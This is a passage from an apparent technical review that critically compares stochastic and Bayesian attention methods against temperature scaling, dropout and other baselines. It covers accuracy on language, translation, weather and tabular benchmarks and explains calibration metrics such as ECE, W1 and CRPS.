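Fan et al. and Zhang et al. both take their point predictions from the mean pass, a shortcut also common in dropout networks. In Bayesian attention modules, the mean pass is exactly the ordinary softmax calculation, so the finished network is deterministic and differs only in how its parameters were trained. The same is almost true of belief networks. Because the network samples nothing when it makes these predictions, any gain in accuracy must come from training with noise and a divergence penalty.

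Both papers report results for fine-tuned versions of ALBERT-base, a compact relative of BERT with about 12 million parameters. The tests were eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks, and two versions of SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The table gives percentages for all tasks except CoLA and STS, which are conventionally scored by correlation, multiplied here by 100. The SQuAD figures are the percentage of answers that match exactly. The last two columns give the k of the Bayesian module, where a higher k means less noise, and the dropout rate inside ALBERT.

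| Task | Deterministic | Bayesian module | Belief network | k | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 100 | 0 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 54.5 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 10 | 0 |
| RTE (entailment) | 75.8 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 85.1 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 5 | 0 |
| QNLI (answers in passages) | 90.9 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 500 | 0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 90.8 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
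| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| STS (similarity) | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 20 | 0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 80.86 | 81.40 | 81.81 | 10 | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.80 | 78.97 | 79.20 | 2,000 | 0 |

The belief network is best on all ten tasks, with gains of 0.4 to 2.7 points over deterministic attention. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations over five runs only for their own method. These are between 0.1 and 0.6 points, so most of the gains are several times larger than the variation between runs. Their scores for the deterministic network and the Bayesian module match those Fan and colleagues had published a year earlier, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues reused those scores. If so, a small difference in software or tuning between the two sets of runs could favour the belief network on every task.

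Small test sets add further uncertainty. Researchers usually evaluate GLUE on its public development sets, which have 277 examples for RTE and 408 for MRPC. The belief network's lead over deterministic attention is therefore about five answers on RTE and 11 on MRPC, while the Bayesian module's lead is about one answer on RTE and eight on MRPC. If two equally good networks differ on 30 RTE questions, with one right and the other wrong each time, the difference in their number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5.5. Repeating the training five times does not remove this uncertainty, because every run is tested on the same questions. The MNLI result is more convincing, since that development set has nearly 10,000 examples and a gain of 1.1 points is over 100 answers.

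The Bayesian module gained 0.5 to 1.3 points where k was 20 or less. Where k was 500 or more, so that the weights barely varied, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.6. This fits the idea that noise in training helps, although the largest gain, on MRPC, came with a relative spread of only about 1.3%. Choosing k separately for each task also gives the method several attempts at a good score. If Fan and colleagues chose k on the same examples they used for the reported scores, the gains would look larger than they are.

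### Translation and captioning

For translation, Fan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used a different kind of network, adapted from Deng and colleagues' system. It has recurrent layers that process the source sentence and generate the translation one word at a time, and it uses attention only to connect these two stages. Both groups trained the network from scratch on IWSLT, a relatively small German–English data set. They report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output's word sequences match a reference translation.

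| Method | BLEU | Parameters | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic attention | 32.77 | 42 million | 0.08 |
| Variational attention, exact sums | 33.68 | 64 million | 0.12 |
| Variational attention, single draws | 33.30 | 64 million | 0.15 |
| Bayesian attention module | 33.81 | 42 million | 0.10 |
| Belief network | 34.23 | 42 million | 0.11 |

Deng and colleagues' variational attention averages over source positions when it predicts each word. The Bayesian module did slightly better with a mean pass, so a gain of about one point does not require averaging at test time. On the larger WMT 2017 English–German data, variational attention raised BLEU from 24.10 to 24.98 without exhaustive tuning.

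The reported variation is 0.02 BLEU for the module and 0.05 for the belief network, far below their gains of 1.04 and 1.46. As with GLUE, no variation is reported for the baseline, whose score Deng and colleagues published in 2018. These results are still better evidence that noise in the attention weights helps than most of the GLUE results, because the module used k = 5, which made its weights vary substantially.

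The gains in image captioning were much smaller. On MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with human captions, Fan and colleagues compared their module with a deterministic baseline that they trained themselves. With the Weibull version, BLEU based on sequences of up to four words rose from 32.2 to 32.8, and CIDEr, which rewards words that human captions of the same image share, rose from 104.0 to 104.5. Two other measures rose by 0.1 and 0.2, with a reported variation of 0.1 on each. The lognormal version scored higher on CIDEr, at 105.0, so there is little reason to prefer one distribution. The deterministic captioner of Xu and colleagues had scored 24.3 on the same BLEU measure in 2015, so later improvements in image features and network design had added far more than random attention did.

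### Whether dropout would do as well

If the gains come from noise in training, other kinds of noise might produce them too. On eight of the ten GLUE and SQuAD tasks, ALBERT used dropout only in the final classifier, at a rate of 0.1. The network had almost no other noise before random attention was added, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of noisy attention weights from the benefit of regularisation in general. On the other two tasks, which did use dropout inside the network, the Bayesian module gained 0.4 points on RTE and lost 0.1 on QQP. But k was 1,000 on both, so these results give little evidence of how the two kinds of noise combine.

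The translation and captioning experiments are more informative because they used dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.5. A gain of more than one BLEU point in a network that already used dropout suggests that random attention can help beyond dropout alone. Establishing this would require testing several dropout rates, including dropout on the attention weights, and giving the baseline as many training runs and as much tuning as the new method.

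These results also come from small, older networks. ALBERT-base has the layout of a 2018 model, and the translation system predates the general move to Transformers. With pretrained language models, both papers added random attention only during fine-tuning and left its use in pretraining to future work. Their results therefore do not establish a benefit for current large language models. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining without dropout gave better results, which is a reason to expect less from added noise at that stage, although a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples can still overfit.

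### Training and prediction costs

Zhang and colleagues say that their method only slightly increases memory and computation. On ALBERT-base, a training step took 0.26 seconds with deterministic attention, 0.35 with the Bayesian module (35% longer) and 0.41 with the belief network (58% longer). The 33,112 steps they used for QNLI would therefore take about 3.8 hours with the belief network instead of 2.4 with deterministic attention. Their claim fits the number of parameters better, since the belief network has 12.4 million and the other two have 11.7 million. In translation, where attention is a smaller part of the network, steps took 25% longer with the Bayesian module and 38% longer with the belief network, and both were faster than variational attention.

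Fan and colleagues' theoretical estimate makes the extra work of sampling look negligible because it overstates the work in ordinary attention. They compare a fixed amount of work per attention weight with d_k × d_v operations in ordinary attention, where d_k and d_v are the numbers of entries in a key and a value. But each weight requires only about d_k multiplications for its score and d_v for its share of the output, so with 64 entries in each, the total per weight is about 128 multiplications, not 4,096. Drawing a Weibull number also takes logarithms and powers, which are slower than multiplications, so a measured increase of a third is less surprising.

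A mean pass of the Bayesian module adds no computation at prediction time, because it does the same calculation as deterministic attention and does not use the prior network. The computation for sampled passes grows in proportion to their number. In Yadav and colleagues' weather model, one deterministic pass took 0.424 seconds and one sampled pass took at most 0.471 seconds. Nineteen sampled passes in sequence would take about nine seconds, or 21 times as long as a single deterministic forecast. Running them in parallel reduces the wait but not the total computation, and it needs more memory.

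In a Transformer that generates text, the passes can share little computation. A random draw in the first layer changes the keys and values in every later layer, so each pass needs its own stored copy of them for the whole text.

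## Measuring calibration

Running 20 sampled passes instead of one is worthwhile only if the resulting probabilities are more trustworthy. Checking this requires a measure of calibration, but a poor model can score well on any of the usual ones. It also requires a strong baseline, because fitting a single number after training often corrects most of a network's overconfidence.

### Scoring a classifier's confidence

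Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are right. The score is the average gap, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of predictions in group g and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.95, of which 85% are right, and 40 with confidence 0.70, of which 75% are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

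The ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. If all 100 predictions share one group, their average confidence is 0.85 and their accuracy is 0.81, so the ECE falls to 0.04 because overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. Small groups raise the ECE by chance. With 40 predictions at confidence 0.70, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 0.06, so the gap of 0.05 is not evidence of miscalibration.

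A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. On 1,273 medical exam questions, Hossain and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.0006 for UAT-LITE combined with temperature scaling, but the model got only 25% of the questions right, about what guessing among four options would give. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.01 on that many questions because of sampling noise, so the 0.0006 is partly luck.

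Two other scores take usefulness into account. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and papers usually report its negative, so that lower is better. The table shows both scores for the 100 predictions, with the outcome being whether each prediction is right, using the original confidences and two corrected versions.

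| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 60, 0.70 for 40 | 0.08 | 0.159 | 0.523 |
| 0.81 for all 100 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.486 |
| 0.85 for 60, 0.75 for 40 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.479 |

The last row is more useful than the second because it separates safer predictions from riskier ones. Only the Brier score and the log-likelihood reflect this difference. However, both also depend on accuracy, so a more accurate model can score better even if its confidence is less reliable. The log-likelihood is also heavily affected by rare confident mistakes. One wrong prediction at confidence 0.999 adds 6.9 to the total negative log-likelihood, about as much as ten predictions at 0.5.

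PAvPU (patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty, a name from image segmentation) is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. It needs a rule for what counts as certain. With a threshold of 0.9, the example has 51 right and certain predictions and 10 wrong and uncertain ones, so the score is 61%. With a threshold of 0.6, every prediction counts as certain and the score rises to 81%, which is the accuracy. PAvPU is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. The 72.21% given earlier for the belief network in visual question answering is a PAvPU. The network's accuracy was 66.92%, so its uncertainty estimates added about five points.

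### Scoring a numerical forecast

For numerical predictions, coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the model's intervals. A model's 90% intervals should contain 90% of the true values. A model could achieve this without making useful predictions, by giving an infinitely wide interval nine times in ten and a very narrow one the tenth time. Researchers therefore also report the average width of the intervals, but comparing widths makes sense only when the coverages are similar.

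Coverage checks one interval, while the rank histogram checks the whole distribution. A model draws S samples, and the rank of the true value is the number of samples below it, from 0 to S. If the model is calibrated, all S + 1 ranks are equally common. W1 measures the distance from this even distribution:

W1 = (1/(S + 1)) × Σ |G_b − b/(S + 1)|, for b from 1 to S + 1,

where G_b is the share of true values with a rank below b. With three samples, suppose the four ranks have shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The true value falls outside the samples too often, so the spread is too small. The cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, compared with 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for an even distribution, and W1 is 0.30/4 = 0.075.

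W1 can be low for an uninformative forecast. Predicting the typical range of January temperatures for every day of the month would score well but wouldn't help anyone plan for tomorrow. Errors can also partly cancel when intervals are too wide in one region and too narrow in another. Like ECE, W1 is too high on small samples. Yadav and colleagues calculate that a calibrated model would have an average W1 of 0.056 on a test set of 31 boats, but 0.013 on 20 such sets pooled together.

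The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines accuracy and spread. It is the average distance from the samples to the true value, minus half the average distance between two samples drawn with replacement. If the samples are 14 and 16 and the true value is 17, the first part is 2 and the second is 0.5, which gives a CRPS of 1.5. A single forecast of 15 would score 2, its absolute error. The spread improves the score here but would worsen it if the true value were 15.

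### Temperature scaling as the baseline

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's output scores by one number T before the final softmax. In the example above, if there are two classes, T = 1.7 lowers the first group's confidence from 0.95 to 0.85, which matches its accuracy. But it also lowers the second group's confidence from 0.70 to 0.62, further below its accuracy of 0.75, so the ECE falls only from 0.08 to about 0.05. Correcting the second group would take T = 0.77. A method that adjusts confidence differently for different inputs could therefore do better in principle.

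When a numerical forecast is a set of samples, temperature scaling multiplies each sample's distance from the mean by T. With T = 3, samples of 14, 15 and 16 become 12, 15 and 18.

Temperature scaling takes very little computation, so any method that takes more should have to beat this baseline. In Hossain and colleagues' timing test, an ordinary pass over a batch of 32 texts took 63 milliseconds, and temperature scaling added less than one millisecond. UAT-LITE took 1,427 milliseconds with ten passes. Temperature scaling also leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it can't reduce accuracy.

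Temperature scaling needs labelled data that the network did not train on. Stochastic Attention needs the same kind of data to fit ν, the number of positions it draws. Comparing it with methods that were not fitted on such data favours Stochastic Attention, so the comparison after temperature scaling matters more.

### UAT-LITE on familiar text

Hossain and colleagues tested UAT-LITE, which damps attention scores using dropout noise, on a fine-tuned BERT model. The tasks were judging whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

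| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Dropout at UAT-LITE's rates | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| UAT-LITE | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Plain dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.089 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
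| BERT with temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Gaussian-process output layer | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

UAT-LITE lowered average ECE from 0.1072 to 0.0964, or about 10%, although the abstract claims an average relative reduction of "approximately 20%". Averaging the three relative changes instead gives a reduction of only about 6%, because ECE on SST-2 rose by 14%. Only MNLI, where ECE fell from 0.0816 to 0.0638, shows a reduction of about the claimed size. The paper also reports an average reduction of about 32% across BERT-family models, but the five reductions it describes (52%, 40%, 25%, 10% and 2%) average 26%.

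Temperature scaling alone reduces the average ECE by about two thirds. Adding UAT-LITE lowers ECE slightly further on SQuAD but raises it slightly on the other two tasks. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that temperature scaling is the stronger method on familiar data, but they recommend the combination, partly for its behaviour on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, these results do not justify UAT-LITE's extra passes. An exception is a small test on medical research questions (PubMedQA), where temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.114 to 0.128 and UAT-LITE lowered it to 0.103, though this result comes from a single training run.

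Temperature scaling barely changes which predictions are the most confident, so a method that changes the network's internal computation could still be better at picking out likely errors. One can test this by dropping the least confident predictions step by step and averaging the error rate of those that remain. On MNLI, this average was 0.145 for BERT alone and 0.148 for UAT-LITE. On SQuAD, it was 0.319 for BERT alone and 0.318 for UAT-LITE, so UAT-LITE did not noticeably improve the ranking on either dataset.

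Hossain and colleagues point out that after temperature scaling, no SQuAD prediction reached a confidence of 0.9, so none could be accepted at that threshold. I think this counts in favour of temperature scaling, because before scaling, 47% of the predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 70% of those were right.

The ensemble of five separately fine-tuned models had a lower average ECE than UAT-LITE, though its ECE was slightly higher on SQuAD. An ensemble's ECE should be considered alongside its accuracy. On PubMedQA, the ensemble cut ECE from 0.114 to 0.051, but its accuracy was 52%, compared with 62% for the single model.

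Differences in ECE between experiments are often larger than the effects being measured. At its default settings, UAT-LITE had an ECE of 0.165 on SQuAD in the main results and 0.068 in a test of its settings. On MNLI, plain dropout at a rate of 0.1 with five passes had an ECE of 0.090, while the version with ten passes had 0.057. That gap is nearly twice UAT-LITE's improvement on the task. The extra passes probably don't explain it, because going from three to ten passes changed UAT-LITE's ECE on SQuAD by at most 0.005.

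### Stochastic Attention on weather forecasts

The largest test of Stochastic Attention uses ClimaX, the weather model from earlier sections, to predict a measure of air pressure patterns at about 5.5 km altitude three days ahead. Yadav and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times, each time fine-tuning the model again and drawing a new calibration year. They scored 17,376 forecasts with 19 samples each.

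Most of the rival methods place a distribution on parameters. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the values the parameters take during training, MultiSWAG combines ten SWAG models, and IVON learns a Gaussian during training. Contextual Dropout computes its dropout rates from the input. Hierarchical stochastic attention, by Pei and colleagues, draws attention weights during training as well. The table gives widths in m²/s², measured after temperature scaling for every method except Stochastic Attention. Accuracy is the correlation between the average forecast's departures from normal and the observed departures.

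| Method | W1 before scaling | W1 after scaling | Interval width | Accuracy | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.225 | 0.068 | 1,040 | 0.969 | 28.6 hours |
| MultiSWAG | 0.224 | 0.068 | 972 | 0.969 | 11.9 days |
| IVON | 0.238 | 0.106 | 1,409 | 0.939 | 14.1 hours |
| Contextual Dropout | 0.115 | 0.069 | 932 | 0.966 | 34.7 hours |
| Hierarchical stochastic attention | 0.186 | 0.041 | 2,453 | 0.784 | 33.0 hours |
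| Stochastic Attention | 0.047 | not tested | 672 | 0.957 | 3 minutes |

The first column makes the gap look larger than it is. SWAG and MultiSWAG score almost exactly 0.225, the W1 of a single forecast repeated 19 times if it were too high as often as too low. They have almost no spread before scaling, so beating them shows little. After scaling, the other five methods score between 0.041 and 0.106, and Stochastic Attention's 0.047 is still significantly better than four of them. This is a real advantage, especially since Stochastic Attention took three minutes to prepare, while fitting a temperature took another 1.3 hours for each of the other methods.

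Stochastic Attention's intervals are narrow partly because they cover too few outcomes. Its nominal 90% intervals covered only 80%, while those of the temperature-scaled rivals covered 92% to 93%. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, raising coverage from 80% to 90% requires intervals about 28% wider, or about 860. At 90% coverage, the intervals of Contextual Dropout, the closest rival, would shrink to about the same width, so Stochastic Attention's lead over it could disappear. Stochastic Attention would probably still have narrower intervals than the other four. Applying temperature scaling to Stochastic Attention would have shown whether its lead remains, but Yadav and colleagues never did so.

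Increasing SWAG's variance by factors of up to 64 tested whether it was simply badly tuned. W1 fell to 0.116 at 64 and was still falling with each doubling, so a larger factor might have lowered it further. Even at 64, SWAG's average forecast had a typical error of 267, compared with 323 for Stochastic Attention at ν = 9.

That loss of accuracy is the main disadvantage of a small ν. Users can still take the deterministic forecast (accuracy 0.968) as their best guess, but the intervals come from samples that are less accurate on average.

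Of the two scores, only CRPS reflects this loss, so they are best at different values of ν. At ν = 9, W1 was 0.040 and CRPS was 153.6. CRPS was lowest at ν = 25, where it fell to 135.4 but W1 rose to 0.093. Yadav and colleagues report that 135.4 is the best CRPS of any method, but they did not scale the other methods for this comparison. SWAG's CRPS of 166.8 is close to the absolute error of a single forecast. With Gaussian errors, giving such a forecast the right spread would reduce its CRPS by up to 30%, to about 120, so a scaled SWAG might well have scored below 135.4.

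Hierarchical stochastic attention has the lowest W1 after scaling, but its intervals are 3.7 times as wide as Stochastic Attention's and its accuracy is by far the lowest. Its uncertainty roughly matches its errors, but the errors are too large for its forecasts to be useful. Pei and colleagues judged the method by whether its uncertainty is low on familiar data and high on unfamiliar data. This doesn't test calibration, because it doesn't compare confidence with how often the model is right.

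### Time series and tables of measurements

Yadav and colleagues tested TimesFM, a pretrained model for forecasting time series, on measurements from electricity transformers, in eight combinations of data set and forecast length. In the combination they describe most fully, Stochastic Attention's 95% intervals covered 87.8% of outcomes. The other methods' intervals covered 4% to 34% before scaling and 93% to 96% after it, when they were 1.4 to 2.6 times as wide as Stochastic Attention's. If errors are Gaussian, Stochastic Attention's intervals would need to be about 27% wider to cover 95% of outcomes, so they would still be the narrowest in this combination.

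Stochastic Attention had the lowest W1 on six of the eight combinations, even after the other methods were scaled, with an average of 0.035 against 0.045 for IVON, the next best. It also had the lowest average error. These are its strongest results, since it improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

The results on eight small tabular datasets from science and engineering are more mixed. Each network was trained from scratch, and Stochastic Attention and ordinary dropout drew their samples from the same trained network. The table compares the two methods by W1 and CRPS before scaling, and by the ratio of dropout's interval width to Stochastic Attention's after scaling.

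| Data set | Coverage of SA's 90% intervals | W1, SA / dropout | Relative width of dropout | CRPS, SA / dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.89 | 0.020 / 0.044 | 1.10 | 0.316 / 0.330 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.019 / 0.054 | 1.21 | 0.354 / 0.382 |
| Naval | 0.87 | 0.007 / 0.024 | 1.20 | 0.0014 / 0.0016 |
| Power | 0.67 | 0.084 / 0.156 | 1.59 | 2.29 / 2.12 |
| Kin8nm | 0.76 | 0.060 / 0.103 | 1.27 | 0.0411 / 0.0397 |
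| Concrete | 0.79 | 0.042 / 0.081 | 1.29 | 3.07 / 3.01 |
| Protein | 0.52 | 0.156 / 0.125 | 1.74 | 2.31 / 1.91 |
| Wine | 0.36 | 0.183 / 0.194 | 2.61 | 0.477 / 0.436 |

Before scaling, Stochastic Attention had a lower W1 than all five competing methods on six of the eight data sets. The exceptions were Wine, where the difference was not significant, and Protein, where dropout was significantly better. Stochastic Attention won 21 of the 40 paired comparisons, tied 18 and lost only the one with dropout on Protein.

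On the five data sets where the networks were least accurate, the rival methods covered 89% to 93% of outcomes after temperature scaling, while Stochastic Attention covered 36% to 79%. Its narrow intervals on these data sets mainly reflect overconfidence. On the three data sets where the networks were most accurate, coverage was similar and no scaled rival had a significantly lower W1.

Split conformal prediction, an even simpler method, gives a similar result. It puts an interval around the deterministic prediction, with one fixed width chosen from held-out errors. Yadav and colleagues compared it with Stochastic Attention using a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty for missed outcomes, so lower is better. The fixed interval did better on the five data sets where the network was less accurate, and Stochastic Attention did better on the other three. On Yacht, Stochastic Attention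 scored 2.93 and the fixed interval scored 3.85, so the input-dependent spread of Stochastic Attention contains useful information when the network is accurate.

All these experiments use MultiSWAG in place of deep ensembles. On ClimaX it is a weak substitute, because its ten models share frozen pretrained parameters and differ only in small trained additions, which may be why their predictions barely differed. On the tabular data, where its ten models were trained from scratch, MultiSWAG had the most accurate average prediction on four of the eight data sets. MultiSWAG and Stochastic Attention were each among the two best methods by CRPS on four data sets.

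### Gaussian-process attention

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* reports better calibration at similar accuracy on image and text classification. *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* reports better performance than earlier Gaussian-process Transformers on several benchmarks. Comparing two Gaussian-process layers can show which is better, but not whether either is worth using instead of temperature scaling.

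In the random-feature method, the variance depends on how similar the query is to the keys, not on the values. Values of 10, 20 and 40 give the same variance as values of 15, 15 and 15. The variance can therefore show that a query is unlike anything in the input, but not that the evidence conflicts. In Stochastic Attention, conflicting evidence does widen the spread.

When the variational distribution is the same as the prior, the training objective contains no divergence term. The network then maximises the average log-likelihood over its own draws, as with hard attention, and this tends to favour less noise. The ELBO alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the draws have the right spread, so calibration has to be measured on held-out data.

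### Whether attention is the right place for randomness

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. A method that samples attention weights may also use a different training procedure, start from a different network, or fit its noise level to held-out errors.

The comparison with dropout on the tabular data comes closest to isolating the effect of attention. Both methods use the same trained network, and scaling fits one number to held-out data for each. On the three data sets with similar coverage, dropout's intervals were 10% to 21% wider, and the difference was significant on two of them. This is modest evidence that noise works better when it depends on the attention weights. However, dropout had better CRPS before scaling on the other five data sets.

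In the UAT-LITE experiments, the control with the same dropout rates tests the damping of the attention scores, not random attention itself. A network with ordinary attention and a Gaussian process in its output layer had the lowest average ECE on these tasks. Hossain and colleagues warn that this result is sensitive to implementation details, and it is hard to judge without the network's accuracy. Still, it does not support the idea that good calibration requires uncertainty in attention.

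Hierarchical stochastic attention produced poor weather forecasts, which also shows that randomising attention is not enough by itself. To test directly whether it matters where the noise is added, one could add noise to another part of the same frozen network, such as the outputs of its feed-forward layers, fit the size of that noise to the same held-out errors, and compare the two placements at equal coverage.

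## Testing on noisy inputs and unfamiliar domains

Most of the calibration tests so far used test data from the same source as the training data. A network in use also receives blurred photographs, new topics and other styles of writing. It will make more mistakes on these inputs, and its confidence should fall to match.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, set out the protocol that Zhang and colleagues later followed. They fine-tune a network on a source dataset and then test it, with no further training, on a target dataset for the same task. There are three pairs:

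- **SNLI to MNLI.** The network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI uses photograph captions, while MNLI covers several kinds of writing and speech.
- **QQP to TwitterPPDB.** The network judges whether two texts mean the same thing, first for questions from the website Quora and then for tweets. TwitterPPDB treats tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, so the meaning of the label changes along with the style.
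- **SWAG to HellaSWAG.** The network picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. HellaSWAG's examples exploit the statistical biases of pretrained models, so this pair combines a new domain with a harder task.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the source and then on the target, for BERT and its better-trained successor RoBERTa.

| Network and pair | Deterministic | Bayesian module | Belief network |
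|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI / MNLI | 90.04 / 73.52 | 90.25 / 73.81 | 90.63 / 74.32 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI / MNLI | 91.23 / 78.79 | 91.29 / 79.11 | 91.70 / 79.86 |
| BERT, QQP / TwitterPPDB | 90.27 / 87.63 | 90.77 / 87.14 | 90.84 / 88.32 |
| RoBERTa, QQP / TwitterPPDB | 91.11 / 86.72 | 91.24 / 86.87 | 91.72 / 87.31 |
| BERT, SWAG / HellaSWAG | 79.40 / 34.48 | 79.44 / 35.18 | 79.57 / 36.23 |
| RoBERTa, SWAG / HellaSWAG | 82.45 / 41.68 | 82.61 / 42.04 | 83.12 / 43.11 |

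The belief network is the most accurate in all 12 comparisons. The Bayesian module is more accurate than deterministic attention in 11 of them, but half a point less accurate with BERT on TwitterPPDB.

The belief network performs slightly better than deterministic networks on both source and target domains, but it doesn't seem to handle a change of domain any better. Its average gain is 1.06 points on the targets and 0.51 on the sources. Zhang and colleagues note that the gains are often larger on the target, and conclude that their method significantly helps a model generalise across domains. But deterministic networks also make far more mistakes on the targets, so there is more to correct. The belief network removes about 4.8% of the errors on the sources and 3.9% on the targets, and the share is larger on the source in five of the six rows.

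The gains are also small for the size of the test sets. On MNLI, 0.80 points is about 39 of 4,907 answers. If two equally good networks disagreed on 10% of the questions, the difference in their number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of about 22 by chance alone. Six gains in the same direction are more convincing than one. But as with GLUE, Zhang and colleagues evidently reused Desai and Durrett's baseline scores, since the figures match to the last digit, so a single difference in setup could explain all six gains.

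### Calibration against simpler methods

Desai and Durrett also tried temperature scaling and label smoothing on the same pairs, but Zhang and colleagues left both out of their comparison. With three classes, label smoothing changes the target probabilities from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which discourages extreme confidence. The table gives ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns use deterministic attention.

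| Network and target | Deterministic | Bayesian module | Belief network | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 7.03 | 6.40 | 5.09 | 3.61 | 3.74 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 3.62 | 2.94 | 2.67 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| BERT, TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 9.21 | 7.43 | 7.15 | 6.30 |
| RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB | 9.55 | 9.50 | 9.42 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| BERT, HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 12.49 | 11.82 | 12.83 | 5.73 |
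| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG | 11.93 | 11.21 | 9.72 | 11.22 | 2.14 |
| Average, targets | 8.88 | 8.63 | 7.69 | 7.36 | 5.22 |
| Average, sources | 2.29 | 2.36 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 7.46 |

The belief network has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than deterministic attention on every target domain, though only by 0.13 points for RoBERTa on TwitterPPDB. On the source domains, it does worse only for RoBERTa on SNLI, where ECE rises from 1.93 to 2.62. The Bayesian module raises that ECE to 2.85 and also worsens BERT's calibration on QQP and TwitterPPDB.

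Temperature scaling beats the belief network on all the sources and four of the six targets. Label smoothing beats it on five targets but makes results on familiar data much worse. Neither comparison favours random attention if the only goal is better calibration.

Much of the belief network's improvement in ECE may also come from its higher accuracy. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so raising accuracy by one point at the same confidence lowers ECE by one point. On the targets, accuracy rose by 1.06 points on average and ECE fell by 1.19, so if this assumption holds, average confidence fell by only about 0.1 points. These figures probably also come from the mean pass, without random draws.

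Temperature scaling works less well when the shift is large, because it uses a temperature fitted to source data. Desai and Durrett report the temperatures that suited each dataset. For BERT, these were close for SNLI (1.20) and MNLI (1.41), but far apart for QQP (1.34) and TwitterPPDB (2.91). With two possible answers, a temperature of 1.34 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.84, while 2.91 lowers it to 0.68. The temperature fitted to SWAG was 0.99, which would leave confidence on HellaSWAG almost unchanged, although HellaSWAG needed 3.61.

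Stochastic Attention has a similar problem, because Yadav and colleagues fit ν to past errors. If the calibration data contained no winter, ν would match the errors of the other seasons. The spread of a winter forecast could still widen, because it also depends on the input, but it would widen by the right amount only if the errors grew in proportion. Leaving a season out of the calibration data would test this directly.

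Label smoothing does not detect unfamiliar inputs either. It probably helps on the target domains because the network is overconfident there and smoothing lowers confidence everywhere. On the source domains, lowering confidence is the wrong correction. Desai and Durrett give no accuracies for their smoothed networks. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) found that a related technique, a strong penalty on overconfident outputs, improves calibration but can slightly reduce accuracy.

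Applying temperature scaling after label smoothing raised ECE on all six source results, by up to 2.6 points. A search for the temperature with the lowest calibration error shouldn't do this, because the options included a temperature of 1, which changes nothing. The search may have optimised something else, such as the fit to the smoothed labels.

The HellaSWAG rows need particular caution because the choice of half affects the results far more than the choice of attention. Desai and Durrett split each development set in two, using one half for development and the other for testing. RoBERTa scored 59.0% on the first half of HellaSWAG and 41.7% on the second, and BERT's ECE was 2.24 on the first and 12.62 on the second. Random halves of about 5,000 questions would not differ this much. HellaSWAG combines video captions with how-to articles, so a split that failed to mix them could be the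 cause.

### Noisy image features

Fan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained visual question answering models on clean images, then added Gaussian noise to the image features, the numbers that describe each region of a photograph. PAvPU is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. All figures are percentages.

| Study and attention | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | PAvPU, clean | PAvPU, noisy |
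|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, deterministic | 66.95 | 61.25 | 70.04 | 65.34 |
| 2020, Bayesian module | 67.02 | 62.89 | 71.21 | 66.75 |
| 2021, deterministic | 66.74 | 63.58 | 71.96 | 68.29 |
| 2021, Bayesian module | 66.82 | 63.98 | 72.01 | 68.58 |
| 2021, belief network | 66.92 | 64.40 | 72.21 | 70.43 |

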